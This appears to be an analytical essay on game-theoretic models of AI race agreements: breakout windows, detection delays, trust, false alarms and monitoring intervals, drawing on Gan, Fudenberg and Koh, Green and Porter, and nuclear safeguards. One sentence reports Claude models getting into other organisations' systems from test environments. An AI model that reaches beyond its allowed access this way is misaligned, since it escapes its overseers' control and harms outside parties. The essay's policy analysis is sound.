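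If the two are equally capable, any secret advance puts the defector in front at once. If merely being in front were decisive, the window would be zero and no amount of monitoring would help. Gan therefore supposes that a breakout becomes decisive only after a certain amount of progress, the amount that takes Δ months at full speed from the start of the contest. With research capacity doubling every year, the window d months into a pause is

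w = 12 log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)].

If Δ is 12, the window is 12 months at the start and 7.0 months a year later, and the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If Δ is 6, the agreement never starts. For evenly matched rivals, the window and the life of the agreement depend almost entirely on how big a lead has to be before it is decisive, and nobody has measured that.

The follower also gains less from cooperating, and has more reason to break out, if the leader expects to end up with 55% of strategic control after an open race instead of 50%. In the main example, this moves the end date from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

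### Deterrence is not prevention

Monitoring at the deterrence threshold deters countries by making a breakout a poor bet, but a country that attempted one would still have a 68% chance of succeeding.

If the payoffs were exactly right, this would hardly matter, because nobody would attempt a breakout. But suppose one country secretly values a successful breakout at 3.5 instead of 3.2. At 0.0319 findings a month, it expects 2.7 from breaking out and 2.5 from complying, so it goes ahead and probably wins. A leader who overestimates the chance of success, or who acts out of fear, is no easier to deter.

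Parties that want to stop breakouts, and not just discourage them, can set a highest tolerable chance of success, β. Gan gives the monitoring this requires as

**m ≥ ln(1/β)/w**

To hold the chance of success to 5% with a 12-month window, m must be ln(20)/12, or about 0.25 findings a month. That is nearly eight times the deterrence threshold and cuts the average detection delay from 31 months to four. If the window is 5.7 months, as it is two years into Gan's pause, the parties need 0.52 findings a month, which is an average delay of less than two months.

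In the worked case, the two countries would not accept the cost of this monitoring. Monitoring at a detection rate of 0.25 a month would cost each country 6.7, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. If each country spent all 1.5 on monitoring, 51% of breakouts would still succeed. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than three quarters before both countries would accept the 5% standard.

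How strict the standard should be depends on what a breakout could do. If the defector would gain only some market share, deterrence is probably enough. If one success could give it lasting control over everyone else, a 68% chance is very hard to accept.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan invented the payoffs and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Changing these values changes the results considerably. If strategic control were worth 8 instead of 4, T would rise to 6.4, C to 4.3 and R to 2.2. The critical window would lengthen from 6.89 months to 8.9, and the agreement would end at about month 11.

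A high risk of catastrophe can prevent monitoring from deterring defection. In the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress, the chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start is 80%, far higher than in the payoff table. At that risk, the control a country could recover by restarting is worth only 0.4, less than the extra cost of development. The country would rather let its rival win than join a race that would probably end in disaster, so it would not restart even if it detected a defection. Gan calculates that the two countries would need 6.1 months of safety research during the pause before the threat to restart became credible. Cooperation would then be possible only until month 10.4.

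In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart the race is credible from the first day. But the countries gain so little by avoiding the race that they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. This kind of agreement therefore works only if the race is dangerous enough that countries will pay to avoid it, but safe enough that each side believes the other would resume it.

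Findings in the game are always true and public, and the other country can act on them at once. Real inspectors need time to confirm leads, which leaves less time to respond before a head start becomes decisive. If they act on weaker evidence to save time, they will sometimes restart a race when no one has defected. The game leaves out this risk, and its monitoring cost covers only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn, so it makes agreement look easier than it is.

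Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it, because the follower's lead is temporary in Gan's own simulation. A follower that breaks out on the first day passes the paused leader after 12 months, but then has nobody to learn from, and its research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Even if the leader never detects the breakout and restarts only when the 36-month pause ends, it is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only that milestone counted, breaking out would not give the follower a decisive advantage. The 12-month window makes sense if a country could do something irreversible with a temporary lead, such as disabling its rival's programme.

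Gan also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement. The prospect of later rounds would help deter a breach that didn't produce a decisive lead, but not one that ended the contest.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It has long based its deadlines on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes the state has already built and tested everything else. The table compares the conversion times in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary with the detection goals in the 2001 edition.

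| Material | Conversion time (2022) | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium in other forms | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals only roughly match the conversion times. A state with plutonium metal and a finished workshop could have made its bomb parts nearly three weeks before a monthly inspection. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, which would take some additional time. But the goals cover only detection, and other governments would still need time to respond.

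The one-month, three-month and one-year goals are no longer a general standard. Even in 2001, the agency could allow itself more time in states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material. The 2022 glossary has no entry for fixed goals. It defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon, and it describes targets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given period. Such a target has the same form as Gan's condition, which is a probability of being caught before the window closes.

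In a report to its board, IAEA (2014) explained that its older method derived a list of inspection activities from conversion times but left out the objectives behind them. Inspectors had come to focus on completing the activities. AI auditors could make the same mistake if an agreement required them to visit every quarter without specifying what they had to find and how soon.

Signatories to an AI agreement would also need to set different detection deadlines for different developers, since one with more compute or a better model could gain a decisive lead sooner. They would have to revise these deadlines often because the time it takes to overtake a rival in AI depends on a stock of chips that keeps growing, unlike the time it takes to convert plutonium, which depends on chemistry and metalworking.

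### A window for companies

No comparable estimate exists for a breakout by an AI company. One possible stand-in is how long a model stays ahead of its competitors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

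This is a rough proxy. It measures how long a model leads, not how long a company does, and companies often overtake their own models. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.9, on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, seven weeks later. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.4 Pro is 155.4 to 165.5, so some changes of lead may be noise.

The seven weeks also start at a public release, when the next leading model may already be in training. A secret advance from scratch would take longer. And if the lead has changed hands 17 times, a seven-week lead has evidently not been decisive. This suggests the true window is longer today. It could shrink if companies used their best models to speed up their own research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. A score based mostly on released models would not show this happening inside a company.

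Even so, suppose the window is seven weeks and the payoffs T, C and R are 5, 3 and 1, as in the first section, so that ξ is 0.69. If rivals could respond at once, a mean detection delay of up to ten weeks would deter a breakout. Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 5% would require a mean delay of 16 days or less.

Rivals could not respond at once, however. In the hypothetical case in the first section, their countermeasures took 44 days to take effect, which would leave only five days for detection in a seven-week window. Deterrence would then require a mean detection delay of about a week or less, and the 5% standard would require a mean of less than two days. A three-month window would leave about 47 days for detection, and a mean delay of nearly ten weeks would still deter defection.

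## Hidden progress and late news in models of two AI firms

A defector that has been found out may keep a lead of a few months while everyone races. This outcome lies between that of a price-fixing cartel, where the defector loses its lead, and that of a successful breakout, where it wins outright. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study AI firms in contests of this kind. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms hold back their development, and either might secretly speed up. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms are already racing, and each might stop if it could rely on the other to stop too.

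In both papers, a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, so any restraint they show is self-interested.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm can develop at any speed from zero (a pause) to 1 (a race) and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. The safety gap is how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. There is no risk until the gap opens. After that, disaster occurs at a rate of λ a year, which may rise but never falls as the gap widens.

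A firm's profit rises with its own capability, A₁, and falls at a lower rate with its rival's, A₂. It is proportional to e^(aA₁ − bA₂), where a is larger than b. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use a = 2, b = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of r = 3, but do not specify the unit of time. If the unit is a year, profits grow 2.7-fold a year when both firms race and 1.6-fold when both keep pace with safety, and a profit due in a year is worth only 5% as much as the same profit today.

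Under the racing plan, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing plan, its speed depends on its position:

- A firm that is behind its rival races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses how large a safety gap to accept, and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it keeps racing.
- Two level firms race while safety knowledge is ahead of them and move at speed g once they reach its limit. If they are slightly past the limit, they pause. If they are far past it, they race, because waiting for safety would cost them too much growth.

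Whether pacing can last depends on how the danger compares with the extra growth from racing. Suppose λ is the same at every positive safety gap. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), which is 0.5 a year in the example. If one firm races and its rival never responds, the racing firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)a, which is 1 a year. These two figures divide the possible levels of risk into three ranges.

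| Disaster rate λ while racing | Chance of disaster within a year | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Under 39% | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | 39% to 63% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Over 63% | Pacing only |

At low risk, nothing can deter a firm from racing. A firm that races alone faces the same danger as if both raced, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability, and it earns at least as much. At high risk, a firm that raced would lose more from the danger than it gained in growth, even if its rival never reacted. Detection speed matters only at intermediate risk, where the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk rises with the safety gap, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

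In the middle region, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 (as a multiple of its current yearly profit) by racing against a rival that always races. If it slows until the rival draws level and then races, it earns 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model, in which competitors should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. The two results are compatible if no commitment would sway the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Even rivals that could be swayed would need to be able to check a commitment before it convinced them.

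The cutoffs are very high because racing adds so much to profits in this example. These firms also lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the harm to society. Faster safety research also helps. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, pacing would give up much less growth, and the middle region would run from a 10% to an 18% chance of disaster within a year.

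### A fixed lag before progress shows

Firms seldom see each other's unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L. A firm's progress earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it becomes public, a time L after the firm makes it.

Suppose L is six months and a firm that had been pacing begins to race on 1 January. Its faster progress first shows on 1 July. The rival starts racing that day, but its own faster progress reaches the market only on the following 1 January. Between July and January, the defector sells models that improve faster than the rival's. This gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, or three months of full-speed work, which it keeps because both firms' models then improve at the same speed. With b = 1, its profits are 28% higher than in a level race for as long as the firms survive.

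The defector's gains and the rival's response take equally long to reach the market. These two waits cancel out, so the defector's advantage comes entirely from the detection delay, L.

Both firms follow a trigger strategy and respond to any breach by racing for good. If Λ(s) is the total disaster risk that builds up in the first s years after the breach reaches the market, the value of breaking the agreement is

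V_break(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − a + bg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(b(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − a + b)s − Λ(s)) ds.

The first integral covers the time when the rival's public models still improve at speed g. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the benefit of the lasting lead. Pacing is worth V_pace = 1/(r − g(a − b)). Fudenberg and Koh prove the following:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag.
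- If it is at or above that cutoff and the risk always stays below (1 − g)a, they can sustain pacing **if and only if L ≤ L\***, where L\* is the lag at which V_break(L\*) = V_pace.
- If it is at least (1 − g)a, they can sustain pacing at any lag.

When λ is constant, the limit can be written out:

L\* = (1/k) ln[ b(1 − g)(r − g(a − b)) / (((1 − g)a − λ)(r − a + b + λ)) ], with k = r − a + bg + λ.

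At λ = 0.75, the midpoint of the middle region, pacing is worth 0.4 of current yearly profit. With no lag, a breach is worth 0.364, so neither firm would attempt it. With a six-month lag, it is worth 0.418, and both firms would be tempted. Pacing and a breach are worth the same at a lag of 3.2 months. The table shows how this limit depends on risk.

| Disaster rate λ while racing | Longest lag that allows pacing |
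|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | None |
| 0.6 a year | 1.1 months |
| 0.75 a year | 3.2 months |
| 0.9 a year | 7.3 months |
| 1 a year or more | Any lag |

The limit is this strict in large part because the defector keeps its lead. If the rival could wipe out the lead as soon as it discovered the breach, the limit at λ = 0.75 would be 7.4 months instead of 3.2. If a lead could decide the whole contest, Gan's response window would apply and the limit could be even shorter. Greater patience lengthens the limit, from 3.2 months to 5.2 when the discount rate falls from 3 to 2.

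As in the repeated game, prompt detection makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. With any positive lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of risk, meaning that neither firm would gain by departing from it alone.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator. In their model, revealing progress early shortens the detection delay even if the product takes just as long to reach the market.

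The model may understate how attractive a hidden breach is. In the model, the lag is fixed, but a real company chooses when to release an AI model and could hide a breach for longer to build a bigger lead. Secret progress in the model also brings no benefit until release, whereas a real company can use an unreleased AI model to speed up its own research. The model also treats secret progress as creating no risk until release, but Anthropic's reports of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments suggest that AI models can do damage before deployment.

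### Waiting to hear that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm decides only when to stop developing. It develops at full speed until then and can never restart. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing. After both have stopped, they keep earning from the technology they have.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate a ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed that its rival's technology would never improve again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither races past this ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. They may stop earlier, but not before a monopolist would.

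Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay, at a rate of ω a year, so the mean delay is 1/ω years. The news is always true, but it doesn't reveal when the firm stopped. Until it arrives, the other firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

A firm that stops first is in a bad position during this delay. Its own technology stands still, its rival keeps improving and taking its profits, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing. Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a case in which the danger is already high enough that both firms ought to stop at once. As multiples of current yearly profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

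- 1/(r + λ − a + b) if both race forever (V_race);
- 1/(r + λ + b) if a firm stops and its rival never does (V_alone);
- 1/r if both stop now (V_both).

A firm that stops first starts with V_alone and has some chance of moving up to V_both when the news arrives. Its expected value is

V_first = V_alone + [ω/(ω + r + λ + b)] × (V_both − V_alone).

This exceeds V_race only if **ω > ra/(λ − a + b)**. If news arrives more slowly than that, a firm whose rival is racing does better to race too. Both may then race until disaster strikes, although each would prefer that both stopped. They could still stop together if each expected the other to do so.

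With the paper's values (r = 0.1, λ = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25), the longest tolerable mean delay is 15 years. The news then has only about a 6% chance of arriving before a disaster, but the gamble is still worthwhile because stopping together is worth 10 years' profit, compared with 1.2 years' profit for racing. The limit depends heavily on patience. It falls to 16 months at an effective discount rate of 1.1 a year, which fits a contest expected to last about a year. The figures below use this higher rate.

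Faster news makes endless racing impossible in this case, but each firm would rather stop second. The firm that stops second continues until it learns that its rival has stopped, so it has the better technology when the race ends. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by carrying on and each hopes the other will give in first. The August revision of *Racing to Ruin* retains this result.

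The war of attrition is short when news travels quickly, because a firm can gain little ground before it hears that its rival has stopped. If news takes a month on average, stopping second is worth about 0.046 of a year's profit more than stopping first, but each month that both carry on costs each firm about 0.057, so neither has much reason to hold out for long.

Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to bound the overshoot, the expected time that development continues past the ceiling. The bound is of order 1/ω, so once news is fast, halving the mean delay roughly halves the longest possible overshoot, though the bound can be a large multiple of that delay. With these values, the bound applies only if news takes less than about 11 days on average.

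| Mean delay of news | Bound on expected overshoot | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8.4 months | 50% |
| 1 day | 16 days | 4% |

These are worst cases, and the actual overshoot could be much shorter. But they show that "of order 1/ω" does not mean "about as long as the delay".

### Why faster news can backfire

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival is rational and will stop once it learns that the other firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

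Firms can then stop in two ways. They can both stop on an agreed date, without waiting for proof. Or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. Each way requires a minimum of trust, which Fudenberg and Koh express as odds, the probability that the rival is rational divided by the probability that it isn't:

- to stop on an agreed date: odds ≥ (V_race − V_alone)/(V_both − V_wait);
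- to stop first: odds ≥ (V_race − V_alone)/(V_first − V_race).

The top line is the same in both and is what a firm loses by stopping if its rival never stops. V_wait is the value of continuing to race after the agreed date and stopping only once the firm has confirmed that its rival kept the agreement. It equals (r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ − a)).

Faster news affects the two thresholds in opposite ways. It helps a firm that stops first, since the rival follows sooner. But it undermines an agreed stopping date, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes less dangerous. If proof would take years, a firm would be in danger throughout the wait, so it may as well stop on trust. If proof would take a few weeks, each firm prefers to wait, so neither stops and the proof never comes.

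The table shows the least trust that each way of stopping requires.

| Mean delay of news | To stop on an agreed date | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 80% |
| 6 months | 48% | 52% |
| 3 months | 59% | 38% |
| 1 month | 77% | 28% |
| None | 100% | 24% |

Two firms that each think the other is 45% likely to be rational can stop on an agreed date if news takes a year to arrive. If better monitoring cuts the delay to six months, they can no longer rely on an agreed date and neither is willing to stop first, so they race until a disaster occurs. If the delay falls to three months, a firm does better by stopping first, and the race can end. At delays between about 4.6 and 7.3 months, faster monitoring has ruled out an agreed date but hasn't made either firm willing to stop first. With the paper's own discount rate of 0.1, the same problem arises at delays between about 7 and 28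 months when each firm thinks the other is 8% likely to be rational.

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones:

1. With low trust, too little for either way of stopping, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.
2. With medium trust, enough for an agreed date but not for stopping first, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
3. With high trust, enough for a firm to stop first, endless racing becomes less likely. If both firms are rational, its probability is at most the square of the required odds divided by the actual odds.

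If news takes a month, this probability is at most 16% when trust is 50%, and at most 1% when trust is 80%. The table's rows for three months or less have no medium zone, because stopping first requires less trust than an agreed date does.

Monitoring cannot fully replace trust. Even with instant news, a firm will stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 24% likely to follow. Cutting the delay from a year to a month lowers this threshold by 52 percentage points, and cutting it from a month to nothing lowers it by only four more.

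### Catching a breach and confirming restraint

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms are already restrained, so hearing no news suggests that the rival still is. A delay in detection helps a firm that cheats, and shortening the delay always makes cheating less attractive. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* have yet to restrain themselves, and no news may mean that the rival is still racing. Delay then hurts whichever firm stops first, but shortening it slightly can make matters worse, with improvement coming only from larger reductions.

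A real pause would require both kinds of news. According to Lawfare, one of Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause is that each lab verify "that the others have actually stopped". Inspectors would first have to confirm this, then keep checking that nobody had restarted. A scheme could do one of these tasks well and the other badly, because evidence of a secret training run can prove a breach, but failing to find such a run does not prove that a company has stopped.

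The trap in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on firms being free to continue work while they wait for confirmation. They might avoid it by agreeing to let inspectors halt work at both firms simultaneously. Without such an agreement, the model gives a reason either to choose monitoring fast enough for one firm to stop first or not to rely on monitoring for the initial stop, because a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than either option.

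Assuming that stopping is irreversible is a strong assumption, since a company that has paused can usually start again. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the ceiling would no longer hold. Firms might race past it because each threatened to resume if the other stopped short, but the threat of a new race could also persuade them to stop earlier. Reversibility makes stopping first less risky, since a firm that nobody follows can rejoin the race after losing some ground. It also makes news of a rival's stop less valuable, because even a confirmed stop is weak evidence of what the rival will do next month.

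### More firms, disputed risk and doubtful signals

With instant news, the argument for stopping at the ceiling works for any number of firms, because each firm in turn can stop knowing that the rest will see it. The results on delay and trust cover only two firms. If one of the six signatories of the White House accord stopped and news reached the other five independently, the last of them would hear after 2.3 times the mean delay, and the danger would last until then. More firms also make it less likely that all will follow. If each of the five is independently 90% likely to follow, the chance that all five do is 59%, and one firm that races on is enough to cause a disaster.

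Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that if the danger depended on how many firms were near the frontier, a firm that stopped would make the race a little safer for those still in it. That might encourage them to continue for longer.

Both papers also assume that firms know the risk and agree on it. In practice, AI companies disagree about it, and the less worried firm's belief sets the longest detection lag at which an agreement can hold. In the pacing example, a firm that believes λ is 0.75 would accept a lag of up to 3.2 months. If its rival believes λ is 0.6, the limit falls to 1.1 months. If the rival believes λ is 0.4, it will race however good the monitoring is.

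Whether confirming a stop helps depends just as much on beliefs about risk. In the example in *Racing to Ruin*, λ is above a, so a firm that learns its rival has stopped wants to stop too. If λ were below a and stayed there, the firm would take the news as a chance to pull ahead, and even perfect confirmation would achieve nothing.

It also matters whether the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh find that if risk persisted after both firms had stopped, a steep rise in risk with further progress would restrain them, but a high existing level of risk would not. Firms that already faced a severe, constant danger would race for longer because they would have little future left to protect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, risk persists during a pause but fades as safety knowledge catches up.

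Even in theory, more transparency does not always improve safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work by Armstrong and colleagues in which developers spend less on safety when they know too much about a rival's progress. An evaluator who reports whether a company has kept its promise may therefore be more useful than one who reports exactly how far ahead it is. The trigger strategy for pacing, however, requires firms to see each other's capability, because the promise limits capability.

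The models' most convenient assumption is that news is always true. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm gains when its rival stops, so a firm still racing would have an incentive to fake a stop. A rival that suspected this would discount even genuine news, which would make stopping first less attractive. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* treats any departure from the agreed pace as a breach, so even a slight error in measuring capability would soon cause honest firms to race.

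## False alarms, unclear rules and private suspicions

Rivals that respond to every sign of a breach will punish honest companies along with the cheats. Suppose that 2% of companies are in breach, and that a monthly check raises an alarm for 80% of them and for 5% of the companies that comply. Out of 1,000 companies, the check flags 16 of the 20 in breach and 49 of the 980 that comply. A flagged company therefore has about a 25% chance (16 in 65) of being in breach.

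The rivals could wait for a second alarm the next month. If the check's errors are independent from month to month, about 13 of the 20 companies in breach would have two alarms in a row, along with only two or three of the 980 others. A company with two alarms would therefore have an 84% chance of being in breach.

Requiring two alarms in a row raises the average time to detect a breach from 1.25 months to 2.8 months. The increase is more than a month because a missed check restarts the count. After two checks, 36% of breaches have not yet set off two alarms, whereas a rule requiring one alarm would have missed only 4%.

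Six companies that all comply can expect their first false alarm after about four months if one alarm is enough, and after about six years if the rule requires two in a row. But the two-alarm rule's 2.8-month wait is too long for companies that fear a breakout with a seven-week response window.

### How false alarms shorten the deadline

The earlier limit on random detection delay assumed that every finding was true. Suppose instead that false alarms arrive at a rate μ while everyone complies, that a breach adds true findings at a rate m, and that nobody can tell the two apart. Any alarm ends cooperation for good. The future value of cooperation over racing then falls from (C − R)/r to (C − R)/(r + μ), because it may end by mistake at any time. A developer with less to lose is harder to deter, and compliance pays only if

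**m ≥ (r + μ)(T − C)/(C − R)**

In the main example, where the contest is expected to last about a year, the longest tolerable mean delay in detecting defection is 10.9 months if there are no false alarms. One false alarm every 20 months cuts that limit to 7.1 months. If each of six companies produces false alarms at that rate, and any one alarm ends the agreement, the limit is 2.6 months.

In this example, the gain from defecting equals the loss from racing, so more sensitive monitoring helps only if it raises m more than it raises μ.

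### Why honest parties punish each other

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others sell. The price falls if a member floods the market, but also if demand is weak. If it drops below an agreed trigger, all the members start a temporary price war, competing normally for a fixed period before returning to the agreement.

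In equilibrium no cartel member cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The members know this but start the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices whenever they believed everyone had complied, any member could flood the market and be excused too. AI developers would face the same problem if a rival's models suddenly improved faster than expected, since the rival might have skipped its safety tests or might have found a better technique.

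The cost of such a scheme is easy to work out. Let p be the monthly chance of an alarm when both developers comply, and q the chance when one defects. A month of defection gains T − C and raises the chance of punishment by q − p, so the punishment must cost a developer at least (T − C)/(q − p). Honest developers suffer it with probability p each month. Ignoring discounting over these short periods, the agreement is worth

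**C − p(T − C)/(q − p)**

a month to each of them.

The table uses monthly payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 for T, C and R. One row applies the 5% and 80% from the opening example to a single alarm for the whole agreement. The other rows use the same evidence with a more or less sensitive trigger and assume normally distributed errors.

| Monthly chance of a false alarm | Monthly chance of catching a breach | Punishment needed | Average monthly payoff |
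|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | None works | Less than racing |
| 20% | 95% | 1.8 months of racing | 2.47 |
| 5% | 80% | 1.4 months | 2.87 |
| 1% | 56% | 1.8 months | 2.96 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 3.7 months | 2.99 |

The trigger that catches nearly every breach makes the agreement worthless, because honest developers would spend too much time racing. They do best with the least sensitive trigger they can back with a long enough punishment. In the last row, though, a breach lasts 3.7 months on average before anyone responds, which may be too long to stop a breakout.

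### Alarms, passed tests and sealed reports

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that seem to speed up a response: a lower interest rate, a shorter period between decisions, and a shorter wait before partners see accumulated information. The three are equivalent when monitoring is perfect. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shortening either the period or the wait makes cooperation harder for patient partners.

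How quickly rivals can respond to a breach depends on whether the signals they see point to bad conduct or good conduct. An employee's complaint is a signal of bad conduct, because complaints are more frequent during a breach, and rivals can respond when one arrives. A passed safety test is a signal of good conduct, so rivals can respond only to the absence of one, which is little evidence of a breach over a short period.

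Suppose developer A's compliance is in doubt but B's is not. A's auditor confirms an average of two safety tests a month while A complies, and none while A skips them. Even if A complies, the auditor confirms no test on 94% of days, so B would learn almost nothing from one day without a confirmed test.

Suppose the auditor reports every L months, and both developers race for a while after an empty report. If A complies, the chance of an empty report is e^(−2L). If A skips tests for a short time dt, it gains 2dt and raises that chance by 2e^(−2L)dt. To deter this, the punishment must reduce A's payoff by at least e^(2L). Multiplied by the chance of an empty report, this means an honest developer loses at least 1 per report on average, however long the interval.

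Daily reports would therefore reduce the payoff from cooperation by about 30 a month, when cooperation is worth only 2 a month more than racing. Fortnightly reports would cancel almost all of that gain, and monthly reports would reduce it by 1, or half. Longer intervals would reduce it even less in theory, but the punishment soon becomes too long to carry out. The punishment is about seven months of racing with monthly reports, three years with reports every two months and 20 years with quarterly reports.

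Batching can also help with complaints. Suppose that false complaints arrive once every 20 months on average and that a breach adds 0.8 complaints a month. Honest developers lose 0.125 a month if they act on every complaint. If the auditor instead reports once a quarter, and the developers race only when a report contains two or more complaints, the loss falls to 0.066. But each punishment then has to last about ten months instead of 1.3.

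The auditor must keep the number of complaints secret from the developers until the report. If a developer learned a week before the report that nobody had complained, it could cheat for that week at little risk, because a single complaint would not trigger a response.

Sealed reports are dangerous if a breach could become decisive before the next report is due, since the auditor might hold the evidence for nearly three months. An agreement could use sealed reports only for routine breaches and require the auditor to pass on evidence of a breakout immediately.

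### Reacting to continuous noise

Some evidence, such as estimates of a rival's computing use or of how fast its models are improving, drifts up and down continuously instead of arriving as separate events. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, show that two companies cannot collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously without sudden events, the companies can react to it quickly, and the information depends only on their total output. As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the most they can earn falls to what they would earn from ordinary competition.

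More frequent reviews leave less to gain from cheating before the next one, but the evidence from a short period is nearly all noise. If developers review it 30 times as often, each review has to deter cheating that would gain only a thirtieth as much, but the chance of a false alarm at each review falls by much less. As reviews become more frequent, false alarms per month keep rising until they cancel out everything the developers gain from cooperating.

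The next table applies this argument to the earlier example, on the assumption that developers can change their behavior only at reviews and that a punishment causes as much loss as the 3.7 months of racing in the last row of the previous table.

| Time between reviews | Average time between false alarms | Average monthly payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Punishment too weak to deter | Same as racing |
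| 3 months | Centuries | 3.00 |
| 1 month | 83 years | 2.99 |
| 1 week | 5.6 years | 2.89 |
| 1 day | 9 months | 2.22 |
| 1 hour | 1.3 months | Less than racing |

An intermediate review interval works best, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz also find. If reviews are four months apart, a cheat gains 8 before the first one, more than the punishment could take away. With hourly reviews, the losses from the false alarms needed for deterrence exceed the value of cooperation.

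Companies that watch the figures continuously cannot solve this by promising to act only on monthly averages. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that if a company sees good figures in the first half of the month, it will take advantage of them in the second half. Each company also expects the other to react to the figures and share the cost of improving bad ones, so both cheat more from the start.

Sudden events are much easier to use as evidence of a breach. If a breach makes complaints 17 times as frequent, a complaint is equally strong evidence whether developers check for complaints monthly or hourly. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that this is why limited cooperation survives when decisions are frequent and the signals are separate pieces of bad news. Developers could therefore respond promptly to an inspector's finding or a leaked memo, and review estimates of a rival's speed periodically.

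The condition about total output matters because nobody can tell from a total who cheated. Any payment that punishes one company then rewards the other, which weakens the other's reason to comply. If the evidence identifies the company, the companies can use a penalty that does them less total harm than a race would. The cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, failed when it relied on a target price. It then made members report their sales every month, so that those who had sold too much could compensate the rest. In an AI agreement, a flagged developer might have to delay its next release by a month. If the alarm was false, the delay would be unfair, but the developer's rivals would gain some of what it lost, and nobody would have to start racing.

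### Public evidence and private suspicion

All of these models assume that evidence is public, meaning that everyone sees the same alarm at the same time and knows that the others see it. Real evidence about a rival may be private. Suppose a former employee of developer B tells developer A that B skipped its tests, while a third developer, C, has heard nothing. If A starts racing, C sees only A breaking the agreement and may retaliate against A. If A waits until C has heard too, B keeps benefiting from the skipped tests.

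Suppose five rivals each learn of a breach independently, after a month on average. The chance that all five know is 10% after one month, 77% after three months and 97% after five. If the first to hear told the others immediately, all five would know after six days on average.

Rivals can also strengthen weak evidence by sharing it. In the opening example, two rivals that each had one alarm about the same company would each put the chance of a breach at 25%. If the alarms came from independent checks, sharing them would raise that estimate to 84% without waiting another month. If both alarms came from the same former employee, the estimate would stay at 25%.

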